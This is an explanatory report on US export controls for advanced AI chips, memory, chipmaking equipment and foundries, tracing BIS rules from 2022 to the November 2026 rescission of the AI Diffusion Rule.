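To export to China under NAC, a seller must have a written purchase order, except for samples, and notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. For repeated shipments under one order, a single notice before the first is enough. BIS and other export-control agencies then review the notice. If they object, the seller cannot use the exception; otherwise, it receives a confirmation number to put in its customs filing. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, fifteen times the number of extra licence applications.

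Sellers using NAC did not have to notify BIS of exports to D:1 and D:4 destinations such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. In every covered country, NAC excluded military users and uses. It also did not override sanctions or, generally, restrictions on particular users and uses, so sellers could not rely on it to supply customers in Russia or Iran.

The original wording was confusing because one exception worked in two ways. It was also unclear about Chinese-owned buyers outside China. The eligibility paragraph grouped them with buyers in D:5 countries, but the notification paragraph mentioned only shipments to Macau or D:5 destinations.

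BIS addressed this by splitting the exception in two, in corrections that took effect in April 2024. NAC kept the notice requirement and now applies to Macau, D:5 countries and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers shipments that need no notice, mainly those to D:1 and D:4 buyers without such a parent. The list of covered countries did not change, but exporters could now tell from the exception's name whether they had to notify BIS.

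### A shorter list for equipment and memory

BIS released a separate rule for chipmaking equipment on the same day as the AI-chip rule, with a different country test. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* extended the US controls on specified machines from China and Macau to all D:5 countries and Macau. Being in group D:1 or D:4 alone does not bring a country under this extension. In December 2023, an American supplier needed a licence under the AI-chip rule to send an H100 to Vietnam, but the new equipment requirement did not apply to a chipmaking machine going there.

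The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) counts 21 other D:5 countries that the equipment rule added. The January 2024 table lists 22 besides China, and Cyprus may explain the difference. Cyprus was in both D:5 and A:6, and the equipment requirement, unlike the chip requirement, does not exempt members of A:5 and A:6. Taken literally, the table puts Cyprus under the equipment requirement but not the chip requirement. The State Department's embargo list overrides the table, so it would settle any doubt.

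BIS used the same shorter list of Macau and D:5 for two other controls, on supplying chips and other goods for supercomputers and on US persons helping advanced chip factories. It applied the long list only to finished AI chips and computers, and to their software and technology.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the AI-chip entry as paragraph 3A090.c but, as with equipment, required a licence only for Macau and D:5 countries. Since then, exporters have not been able to tell from the control number alone which countries are covered. An H100 and a loose stack of high-bandwidth memory are both in ECCN 3A090, but only the H100 needs a licence for Saudi Arabia under the destination rules.

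The lists probably differ because the goods are used differently. A finished AI chip is useful to anyone with a server and electricity, and a reseller can easily pass it on. Chipmaking machines need a factory, specialist installation and regular servicing, so they are much harder to use secretly after being diverted. Memory stacks are small and easy to ship, but they are useful mainly to companies that can package them with a processor. BIS's main worry about memory was that Chinese companies would use it to build their own AI chips, and the shorter list already covers China. It would not stop a reseller in Vietnam from buying stacks legally and then sending them on to China in breach of the rules.

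### One order in December 2022 and December 2023

Suppose an American seller receives the same order for H100s from six customers, each in a different country. Every buyer is a locally owned civilian company with no parent company in another country, and none is on the Entity List. The table shows the country groups that matter for the AI-chip rule, as they stood on 1 January 2024.

| Destination | Relevant groups | December 2022 | December 2023 |
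|---|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | licence, presumption of denial | licence, presumption of denial |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | no licence | licence, presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | D:1 | no licence | licence, presumption of approval |
| Israel | D:4 and A:6 | no licence | no licence |
| Malaysia | none | no licence | no licence |
| Germany | A:5 | no licence | no licence |

In December 2022 the chip control named China directly, so a country's group membership made no difference. In December 2023 group membership decided every case. The result was the same for Germany and Malaysia, but for different reasons, as Germany was a close partner and Malaysia was on none of the lists the rule used.

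The table covers only the AI-chip rule. An older control on high-performance computers can also apply to complete systems, and BIS acknowledged that some products exceed the limits in both. Nvidia may also have needed a licence for sales to Saudi Arabia before November 2023, depending on which Middle Eastern countries and customers the summer letter covered.

Suppose the Malaysian and Vietnamese buyers are both fronts for a customer in Shanghai. In December 2022, the customer could have bought the chips through either one without an application to BIS. A year later, the order through Vietnam would have required a licence application, giving US officials a chance to notice that the buyer had no data centre, but the order through Malaysia still would not have required one.

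## Rules that follow the company or the factory instead of the destination

BIS introduced the headquarters test in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, which a list of restricted countries could not prevent. Another rule gives BIS authority over chips that never pass through the United States, based on the technology used to make them. Since January 2025, BIS has also regulated foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, according to who designed the chip.

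### The headquarters test

The headquarters test in section 744.23 of the EAR (*“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*) applies to chips sent outside the covered country groups, where the destination alone would not require a licence. The exporter needs a licence if they know that a chip is "for an entity" with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent company there. BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

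Suppose two companies in Frankfurt each order H100s, one German-owned and the other a subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Germany is not a covered destination, so the German-owned company can buy without a licence. The subsidiary needs one, and BIS reviews its application with a presumption of denial. The German-owned company would also need a licence to resell its H100s to the subsidiary, because that would be an in-country transfer to a Chinese-owned company.

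The test reaches further for high-bandwidth memory because the destination rule for memory covers fewer countries. A locally owned buyer in Vietnam needs no licence for this memory, but a Chinese company's Vietnamese subsidiary does.

The February 2025 text of section 744.23 applies the test only to this memory and to weaker data-centre chips. BIS had rewritten the section in January 2025, when the worldwide licence requirement began to cover the strongest chips. BIS withdrew that requirement in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. According to the same document, a licence was already required to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

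### What counts as an ultimate parent

Section 744.23 does not define "ultimate parent company". In ordinary business usage, the term means the company at the top of the chain of ownership. The test depends on where that company has its headquarters, which may differ from where it is registered. Alibaba's listed parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in China, so the test covers its foreign subsidiaries.

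The section also sets no ownership percentage for the test, although BIS uses one elsewhere in the same section. In deciding licence applications, it presumes approval for some buyers from the United States and partner countries unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of them. The lack of a percentage leaves some cases unclear:

- A joint venture in which a Chinese and a German company each own half has no obvious single parent.
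- A company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore, with no parent company in China, falls outside the literal wording.
- A Chinese company could move its headquarters abroad or spin off a foreign business.

BIS addressed some of these cases in its November 2026 rule on data centres. It expects exporters to find out whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country own or control a data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this appears to extend the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

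### What an exporter has to know

The headquarters test applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the facts that trigger it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, so a seller who strongly suspects that a buyer has a Chinese parent cannot proceed just because nobody has confirmed it.

BIS can also remove doubt about whether an export needs a license by issuing an "is informed" notice, as it did to Nvidia in 2022. It can give the notice orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. The absence of a notice does not mean that an export is allowed.

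The knowledge standard protects an honest seller whom a buyer has deceived. But it relies on sellers to detect hidden parent companies, and sellers have a commercial interest in completing the sale.

The phrase "for an entity" has caused a separate dispute. In November 2026, BIS said the phrase had always covered purchases on a Chinese company's behalf and some remote use of chips. Many companies had not understood this.

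### The Entity List and the 50 per cent rule

The headquarters test covers every company from Macau or a D:5 country, but only for advanced chips and a few related items. BIS can require a licence for a much wider range of goods when it names a company or institution on the Entity List.

For years, a company on the Entity List could easily avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) explains that BIS did not apply a parent's restrictions to a legally distinct subsidiary.

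Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies became subject to the same restrictions as its owners. The rule covered owners on the Entity List, owners on BIS's list of military end users and certain companies under Treasury sanctions. According to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025), BIS modelled it on a rule that the US Treasury already used for financial sanctions.

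Exporters have to add together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a business and another owns 25 per cent, the total is 55 per cent and the business is covered. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. Indirect ownership also counts, and BIS adopted the Treasury's method for calculating it (Stinebower 2025, *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule*). Under that method, if a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both are covered, although the listed company's economic share of B is only 25 per cent.

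A smaller stake did not trigger the restrictions automatically, but BIS treated a significant minority holding or overlapping board members as a warning sign that the seller had to resolve. Sellers had to investigate ownership themselves because the government's screening list does not include unlisted affiliates. The Entity List rules, unlike the headquarters test, can make a seller liable for an unlicensed shipment even if it did not know who owned the buyer.

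The table applies both rules to an order for H100s from five companies in Frankfurt.

| Buyer | Headquarters test | 50 per cent rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| German company with German owners | no licence | no licence |
| Subsidiary of an unlisted Shanghai company | licence | no effect |
| Subsidiary of a listed Shanghai company | licence | licence |
| German company with two listed Chinese shareholders, holding 30 and 25 per cent | unclear, because neither is plainly the parent | licence |
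| German company with one listed Chinese shareholder, holding 20 per cent | no licence | warning sign to resolve |

BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earths. During the suspension, as before the rule, a legally distinct subsidiary did not inherit its parent's Entity List restrictions.

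The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, with the 50 per cent rule returning the next day unless BIS postponed it again. A seller needs to check whether BIS did so before relying on the older approach.

The suspension mattered less for AI chips than for other goods because the headquarters test remained in force. A Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary still needed a licence for H100s whether or not its parent was on the Entity List. For these chips, the suspension mainly affected companies with several listed shareholders and no clear parent.

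### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

A chip made in Taiwan may contain too little US content to be subject to the EAR on that basis. BIS closed this gap in 2022 with the advanced computing FDP rule, which is section 734.9(h) of the EAR. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives the version in force before January 2025.

Suppose a company in Munich designs an AI chip, the foundry TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor sells it to a customer in Riyadh. The chip never enters the United States, and no American company owns it. The seller works through four steps to find out whether US law applies.

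1. **Check the type of item.** The rule covers chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in 4A090 and some related items. If the Munich chip's performance puts it in 3A090, it meets this condition.
2. **Trace the technology.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain software or technology subject to the EAR. It also qualifies if the factory, or a piece of equipment essential to production there, is itself the direct product of certain US software or technology. Testing equipment counts. TSMC uses American machines to make advanced chips, so the Munich chip meets this condition even if its designers used no American software.
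3. **Check the destination and the parties.** Under the version in force from November 2023, the chip had to be going to a covered destination or to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so the sale to Riyadh met this condition.
4. **Check whether the sale needs a licence.** A sale to Saudi Arabia does, with a presumption of approval for a locally owned buyer.

Almost any chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 will meet the US technology test. BIS describes it as "extremely challenging" to exceed the thresholds without US technology, software or tools. US officials therefore have authority over a sale by a German company to a Saudi one.

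Foreign foundries have a practical reason to comply, because they depend on American machines, software and servicing. BIS can put a foreign company that breaks the rules on the Entity List, which could cut off those supplies.

### How the FDP rule spread from China to the whole world

BIS has widened the destination step several times.

| Date | Where foreign-made AI chips came under the rule |
|---|---|
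| October 2022 | China, including Hong Kong |
| January 2023 | China and Macau |
| November 2023 | D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries not in A:5 or A:6, and companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| January 2025 | worldwide |
| November 2026 | worldwide scope kept |

The 2023 version also covered sales that involved a Chinese company that was not the final customer. According to a Wiley alert, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, BIS added a note to capture complex supply chains. A Chinese company could be the purchaser, an intermediary receiving the goods, or the end user. If a Chinese trading company bought Taiwan-made chips for a German factory, the sale came under US law even though the chips would stay in Germany.

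Section 744.23 also requires a licence to send technology that is subject to the EAR out of China, or another covered country, for the production of a 3A090 chip. When a Chinese company designs an advanced chip and sends the production data to a foundry in Taiwan, that data can be subject to the EAR if US technology or software was used to create it. The licence requirement can therefore stop the order before the foundry has made anything.

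BIS made the foreign direct product (FDP) scope worldwide as part of its January 2025 licensing rule. In May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the licensing rule, and companies were then unsure which parts were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm calls it a "major development" that BIS kept the worldwide FDP scope while withdrawing the rest of the licensing rule.

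A German-owned company can still buy Taiwan-made H100s without a licence, but the worldwide scope now makes those chips subject to the EAR from the start. They remain so after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review. BIS no longer has to establish that a chip was on its way to a covered country or company to have authority over it, so it can apply the Entity List or the new data-centre control to chips already installed in Germany.

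### Why BIS put new duties on foundries

The FDP rule gave BIS authority over chips from foreign foundries, but a foundry still had to know which of its products 3A090 covered. Chinese companies could therefore design their own AI chips and have them made abroad if the foundry did not recognise that the chips were covered.

Foundries often rely on the customer's description of a chip. According to BIS, contracts can prevent them from analysing confidential design files, and a chip's performance can be hard to judge even from those files. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also meet the 3A090 thresholds.

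Designers could also hide a chip's performance by splitting production between a foundry, which makes pieces of silicon called dies, and a packaging company, which can combine several dies in one product. A designer could order dies with 40 billion transistors each, just below the warning level, and have the packaging company join two into a product with 80 billion.

BIS said the risk was "not hypothetical" and referred to persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In the same month as the foundry rule, it added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

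### The presumption in the January 2025 rule

Foundries had to comply with the new rule from 31 January 2025. BIS based it on the production process and the transistor count, which are easier to check than performance. The foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packager.

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are processor chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship one must presume that it is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. Phones, cars and cameras also contain chips from these processes, so the presumption covers many products that have nothing to do with AI data centres. The January 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome it:

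- **The designer's status.** The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packager's check.** A packaging company on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

The transistor count covers the finished package, so the two dies in the earlier example would count as 80 billion. If the count is low enough, the foundry can treat the chip as an ordinary one.

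BIS named the approved companies in the rule. The original list of designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most are American. The others are Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, Nokia of Finland, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan. The list of packagers has 24 names, among them TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE.

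To join either list, a company applies to BIS, and a committee of several US agencies considers its compliance record, ownership, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply. BIS said these companies might face pressure to give foundries false information.

### Authorized designers

Vetting every small design company would take time, so BIS created "authorized" status as an interim category. A designer qualifies if it meets three conditions:

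- It has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in A:1 or A:5. Country Group A:1 consists mainly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent there.
- It agrees to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

Foundries report every three months on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers, including product names and quantities. They also complete a questionnaire about each designer, covering points such as whether the designer is a genuine business, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the answers raise a concern, the foundry has to resolve it before going ahead.

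BIS argued that companies in these countries were less likely to lie about their chips, because their governments shared the US interest in preventing diversion. The foundry rule therefore still depends on a list of countries, but the list applies to where the chip's designer is based.

BIS had planned to tighten the category on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would be authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026 in a rule that took effect on 7 April. A designer that applies on the last day would therefore stay authorized until the end of June 2027.

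### The tightening of November 2026

Designers in any country could use the checks by foundries and packagers. 이형두 (2026) reports in the South Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that small designers without approved status were the main users. He describes the evasion that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia that splits a design into parts that are each below the transistor limit and orders them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan.

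Since 19 November 2026, neither check has been available if the designer is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. National Law Review advises foundries to screen existing customers again for both location and parent company.

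BIS also added a licence requirement based on the designer. A foundry or packager needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Without this rule, the withdrawal of the worldwide licence requirement would have let a foundry ship such a chip from Taiwan to a locally owned buyer in Germany without a licence, even if the foundry knew little about the designer.

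The burden falls partly on countries that the United States does not suspect of diverting chips. Six South Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They can no longer clear chips for designers in the affected countries, and 이형두 reports concern that this will hurt Samsung's foundry and the packagers.

Israel is in Country Group A:6, so an Israeli company can buy H100s without a licence. But Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so an Israeli company cannot be an authorized designer. Holland & Knight warned that Israeli designers of advanced chips would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. An Israeli start-up that has TSMC make a powerful AI chip now needs a licence to receive the chip in Israel, although it could import an Nvidia chip of the same performance without one.

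The effect on Israeli designers of small chips is less clear. Israel is also in D:4, and National Law Review describes the change as covering all designers in D:4, which would prevent Israeli designers from relying on the transistor count. BIS's summary, however, refers to designers in destinations that "face a license requirement" for AI chips. Israel does not face one because it is in A:6. On that reading, an Israeli designer could still use the foundry's or packager's check.

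### One chip order through the test

Suppose a locally owned start-up in Singapore designs a chip for security cameras. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a 7-nanometre process, and ASE, an approved Taiwanese packager, assembles it. The finished chip has 12 billion transistors, and its performance is far below the 3A090 thresholds. The start-up wants it shipped to a locally owned customer in Germany.

1. **Production process.** Seven nanometres is below the 16/14-nanometre line, so TSMC and ASE must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a.
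2. **US jurisdiction.** TSMC makes the chip with American equipment, and the FDP rule applies worldwide. Once the companies presume that the chip is in 3A090.a, they must also treat it as subject to the EAR.
3. **The designer's status.** The start-up is not on the approved list. It cannot be authorized either, because Singapore is in A:6 but not in A:1 or A:5.
4. **Transistor count.** Before 19 November 2026, ASE could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which ended the presumption. It can no longer do this for a designer in Singapore.
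5. **Licence.** The presumption stands and the designer is neither approved nor authorized, so the shipment needs a licence even though Germany is a close partner.

Changing only the designer changes the result.

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | no licence (approved) | no licence (approved) |
| German company that gives TSMC the required information | no licence (authorized) | no licence (authorized) |
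| Locally owned Singapore company | no licence (transistor count) | licence |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company | no licence (transistor count) | licence |
| Israeli company | no licence (transistor count) | depends on how BIS treats Israel's place in both D:4 and A:6 |

The two Singapore companies receive the same treatment in both periods. If the Shanghai company hides its ownership, TSMC may be unable to tell the two apart, and either could describe its chip falsely. BIS now requires approval or a licence for both, so the honest camera-chip company must also comply with a rule aimed at the other. It can apply for approved status, but until BIS approves it, every shipment needs a licence.

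## The January 2025 worldwide licensing rule and its withdrawal

Until January 2025, an exporter could sell an H100 abroad without a licence unless a rule covered the destination, the buyer or the use. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for every destination in the world but exempted some sales. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later as 90 FR 4544.

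The worldwide requirement covered only the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them. BIS left weaker data-centre chips under the country-group test, and high-bandwidth memory under the shorter list of Macau and Country Group D:5. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025.

### Three tiers of countries

The exceptions and review policies effectively sorted the world into three tiers. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* counts as 25 destinations. About 120 countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

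| Tier | Destinations | Sale of H100s to a locally owned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close partners | no licence, under a new exception |
| Middle | everywhere else | licence, with a presumption of approval up to a national cap and a policy of denial above it; small orders exempt |
| Bottom | Macau and D:5 | licence, presumption of denial |

The top tier, listed in BIS's *Part 740*, had twelve European members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The other six were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Some sources count 19 members because the list also includes the United States. Its inclusion mattered for buyers abroad with an American parent company.

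The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. It also left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore.

In October 2023 BIS had reused its old country groups, but for the January 2025 rule it wrote a new list that did not match them. Austria, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all in group A:5, so companies based there had been able to buy any number of H100s without a licence. The new rule put those countries in the same tier as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. It put Taiwan, which was only in A:6, in the top tier.

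The exception for the top tier, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), depended on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. A buyer in Berlin with a Polish parent company did not qualify under the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. A qualifying buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the top tier without permission from BIS. It also had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the tier for training the most advanced AI models.

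### One country's allocation in H100s

Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At about 16,000 TPP for an H100, this comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 chips

The figure was a total for all three years, and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward it. It was the same for every country, so India's allocation was no larger than Portugal's, although India has more than a hundred times as many people. BIS measured the allocation in computing power, so buyers choosing chips twice as powerful as the H100 would have used it up with half as many.

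A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to about 98,800 H100s, by giving Washington security assurances. BIS set no figures for the years after 2027, citing changing security needs and the pace of the AI industry in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

### Small orders

A buyer outside Macau and D:5 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,680 H100s) without a licence. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a corporate group could not multiply its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer within 30 days and give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (200 H100s). According to the notice to exporters *New BIS License Type C75*, the exemption did not cover sales through distributors, and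 the permitted quantities were well below what training the most advanced models requires.

Chips sold this way did not use up the national allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Thirty unrelated buyers in Malaysia, each ordering up to the limit, could have brought in more H100s in one year than the country's allocation allowed over three years. The parent-company rule would not have stopped a single owner who hid the connection from doing the same through thirty front companies.

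BIS also left it unclear whether the exemption reached Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. The exemption's own terms excluded only Macau, D:5 countries and companies based there. But a general restriction elsewhere in Part 740 listed the exceptions that sellers could use for AI chips going to D:1 and D:4 countries, and the list did not include this exemption.

### Approved data-centre operators

Large operators could apply for one of two approvals to avoid the caps. Companies with headquarters in the top tier could become Universal Validated End Users. Another notice, *New BIS License Types*, explains that this single authorisation let them build data centres anywhere outside Macau and D:5 countries, within limits on where they placed their computing power. Any company without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country could apply to become a National Validated End User, which gave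 it its own allocation in a particular country.

Neither kind of operator counted against the host country's cap. On its information page, BIS gives the example of a company that first imports chips under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's allocation. Once the company becomes a national validated end user, its purchases count against its own allocation instead. The national cap therefore limited only the chips that went to operators BIS had not vetted, not the total number of chips in the country.

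To pass the vetting, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and further conditions on staff, suppliers and cybersecurity. BIS also required them to report investments from Macau and D:5 countries, except those below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. According to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, they needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so.

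Even without such an approval, a company headquartered in a top-tier country would have had a presumption of approval when applying for an ordinary licence, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A German cloud provider expanding in Thailand would therefore have started from a better position than a Thai one.

### The control on model weights

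As well as chips, the rule controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS put the controlled weights in a new entry, ECCN 4E091, and required a licence to send them to any country. It set a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the top tier.

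The entry did not cover published weights, or the weights of any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model, since there is little point in restricting weights when those of an equally capable model are free to download.

The control on model weights closed a gap left by the chip caps. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the rule a "full-stack" approach because it covered chips, cloud access and the theft of weights.

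### The case for the rule

BIS argued that the most capable AI models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits if vetted operators ran them under secure conditions. It wanted to prevent what it called the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. It was concerned about how many chips were sold as well as who bought them. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS presumed approval for each sale to a Gulf state and set no limit on the total, so a buyer could build a very large cluster through a series of licences. In Malaysia or Indonesia, a locally owned company could build one without applying to BIS.

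The intelligence and homeland-security assessments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited for these dangers date from 2024 and concern what AI models might make possible. They do not show that chips in Portugal or Switzerland were a threat. In November 2026 BIS, under the administration that had rejected the rule, found a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in the five countries it added to the controls, all of which would have faced caps from May 2025. That finding gives some support to the concern about those five countries, but none for capping the rest of the 120.

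The caps were also meant to give Washington bargaining power. A middle-tier government could improve its terms by promising better security, though Harithas points out that it could not move into the top tier. In December 2025, BIS's list of countries that had given such assurances was still empty. This is weak evidence about whether the idea would have worked, because a new president took office a week after the rule came out, and governments had good reason to wait. The Trump administration later made agreements with individual Gulf states, so it evidently did not need a worldwide cap to bargain with countries that already needed licences.

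### The case against it

On the day the rule was released, an Nvidia vice-president called it "unprecedented and misguided" and wrote that it would "do nothing to enhance US security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia stood to lose sales, and "nothing" was too strong, since a licence requirement in Malaysia would have made officials look at buyers whom nobody in government was checking. Its objection was stronger for countries such as Portugal, where BIS had not identified a diversion problem. American technology companies were divided, and Steptoe reports that several prominent firms criticised the rule while other AI companies publicly supported it.

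US partners and allies also protested, which Morrison Foerster describes as part of the background to the withdrawal. Harithas treats the effect on them as collateral damage. Some of the countries left out had no plans for anything close to 49,000 H100s, so the cap might not have mattered to them for years, but their buyers would still have faced licences and paperwork that their neighbours did not. The rule would also have divided the European Union's single market. A company in Munich selling surplus H100s to one in Kraków would have needed US permission, while a sale to Milan could have gone ahead under the exception.

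The rule would have created the most administrative work for mid-sized cloud providers in the middle tier. They needed too many chips for the small-order exemption, so each would have had to choose between applying repeatedly for licences and going through a security review designed for very large operators. A top-tier buyer would have signed one certificate, and a university buying a few hundred chips could have used the exemption.

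The last objection was that customers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones, and might then stay with Chinese software and suppliers. This depended on Chinese companies having chips to spare. US controls on foundries, memory and chipmaking equipment were limiting their output, while the controls on Nvidia's chips were increasing Chinese demand for domestic chips. The objection would have become stronger if Chinese production had grown while the caps stayed fixed. BIS withdrew the rule before the caps took effect, so they never forced customers to choose.

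### May 2025: BIS stops short of repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced a "rescission" of the rule, but that day Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, only told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the withdrawal on the grounds that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler said the administration wanted to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had claimed the same aim, but the two administrations disagreed about which countries to trust without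 a cap. The announcement did not name any such countries.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. The first warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. The second covered the use of American chips to train and run Chinese AI models, and the third explained how to spot diversion. The Huawei warning suggests that officials took Chinese competition abroad seriously, but it does not show that Huawei was winning many foreign customers.

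The deadline for public comments on the rule fell two days later, after BIS had abandoned it. The docket, which BIS (2025) had opened in January, closed with 67 comments.

### Eighteen months on the books

The government did not complete the promised repeal until November 2026. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that the government said it would not apply. Section 742.6 still included the 790 million TPP allocation in April 2026, and the regulations still included the exception for the top tier and the security guidelines for data-centre operators that August.

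In practice, the rules for most sales were clear enough. The law firm O'Melveny told exporters that they could continue shipping to countries that would have faced caps, such as India, Switzerland, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would no longer face a cap, but the October 2023 licence requirement still applied to them.

This was not clear from the written rules. In January 2025 BIS had moved the strongest chips from the country-group paragraph of section 742.6 to the new worldwide one, leaving only the weaker data-centre chips in the older paragraph. An exporter that treated the worldwide paragraph as void would have found no regional-stability requirement for sending an H100 to China, which BIS did not intend. In January 2026 the agency put its new review policy for China in the same part of the section as the abandoned caps, which it left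 unchanged. Exporters had to read the worldwide paragraph as if it covered only the countries on the 2023 list.

This arrangement rested on a press release and an instruction to officials. A company that shipped H100s to Zurich without a licence was following the government's stated policy but not the text of the regulations. BIS could have changed its enforcement policy much faster than it could write a new rule.

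### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that added the five new countries and the data-centre control.

| Part of the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for every destination | removed |
| National allocations and the list of top-tier countries | removed |
| Exceptions for top-tier buyers and small orders | removed |
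| Control on model weights, ECCN 4E091 | removed |
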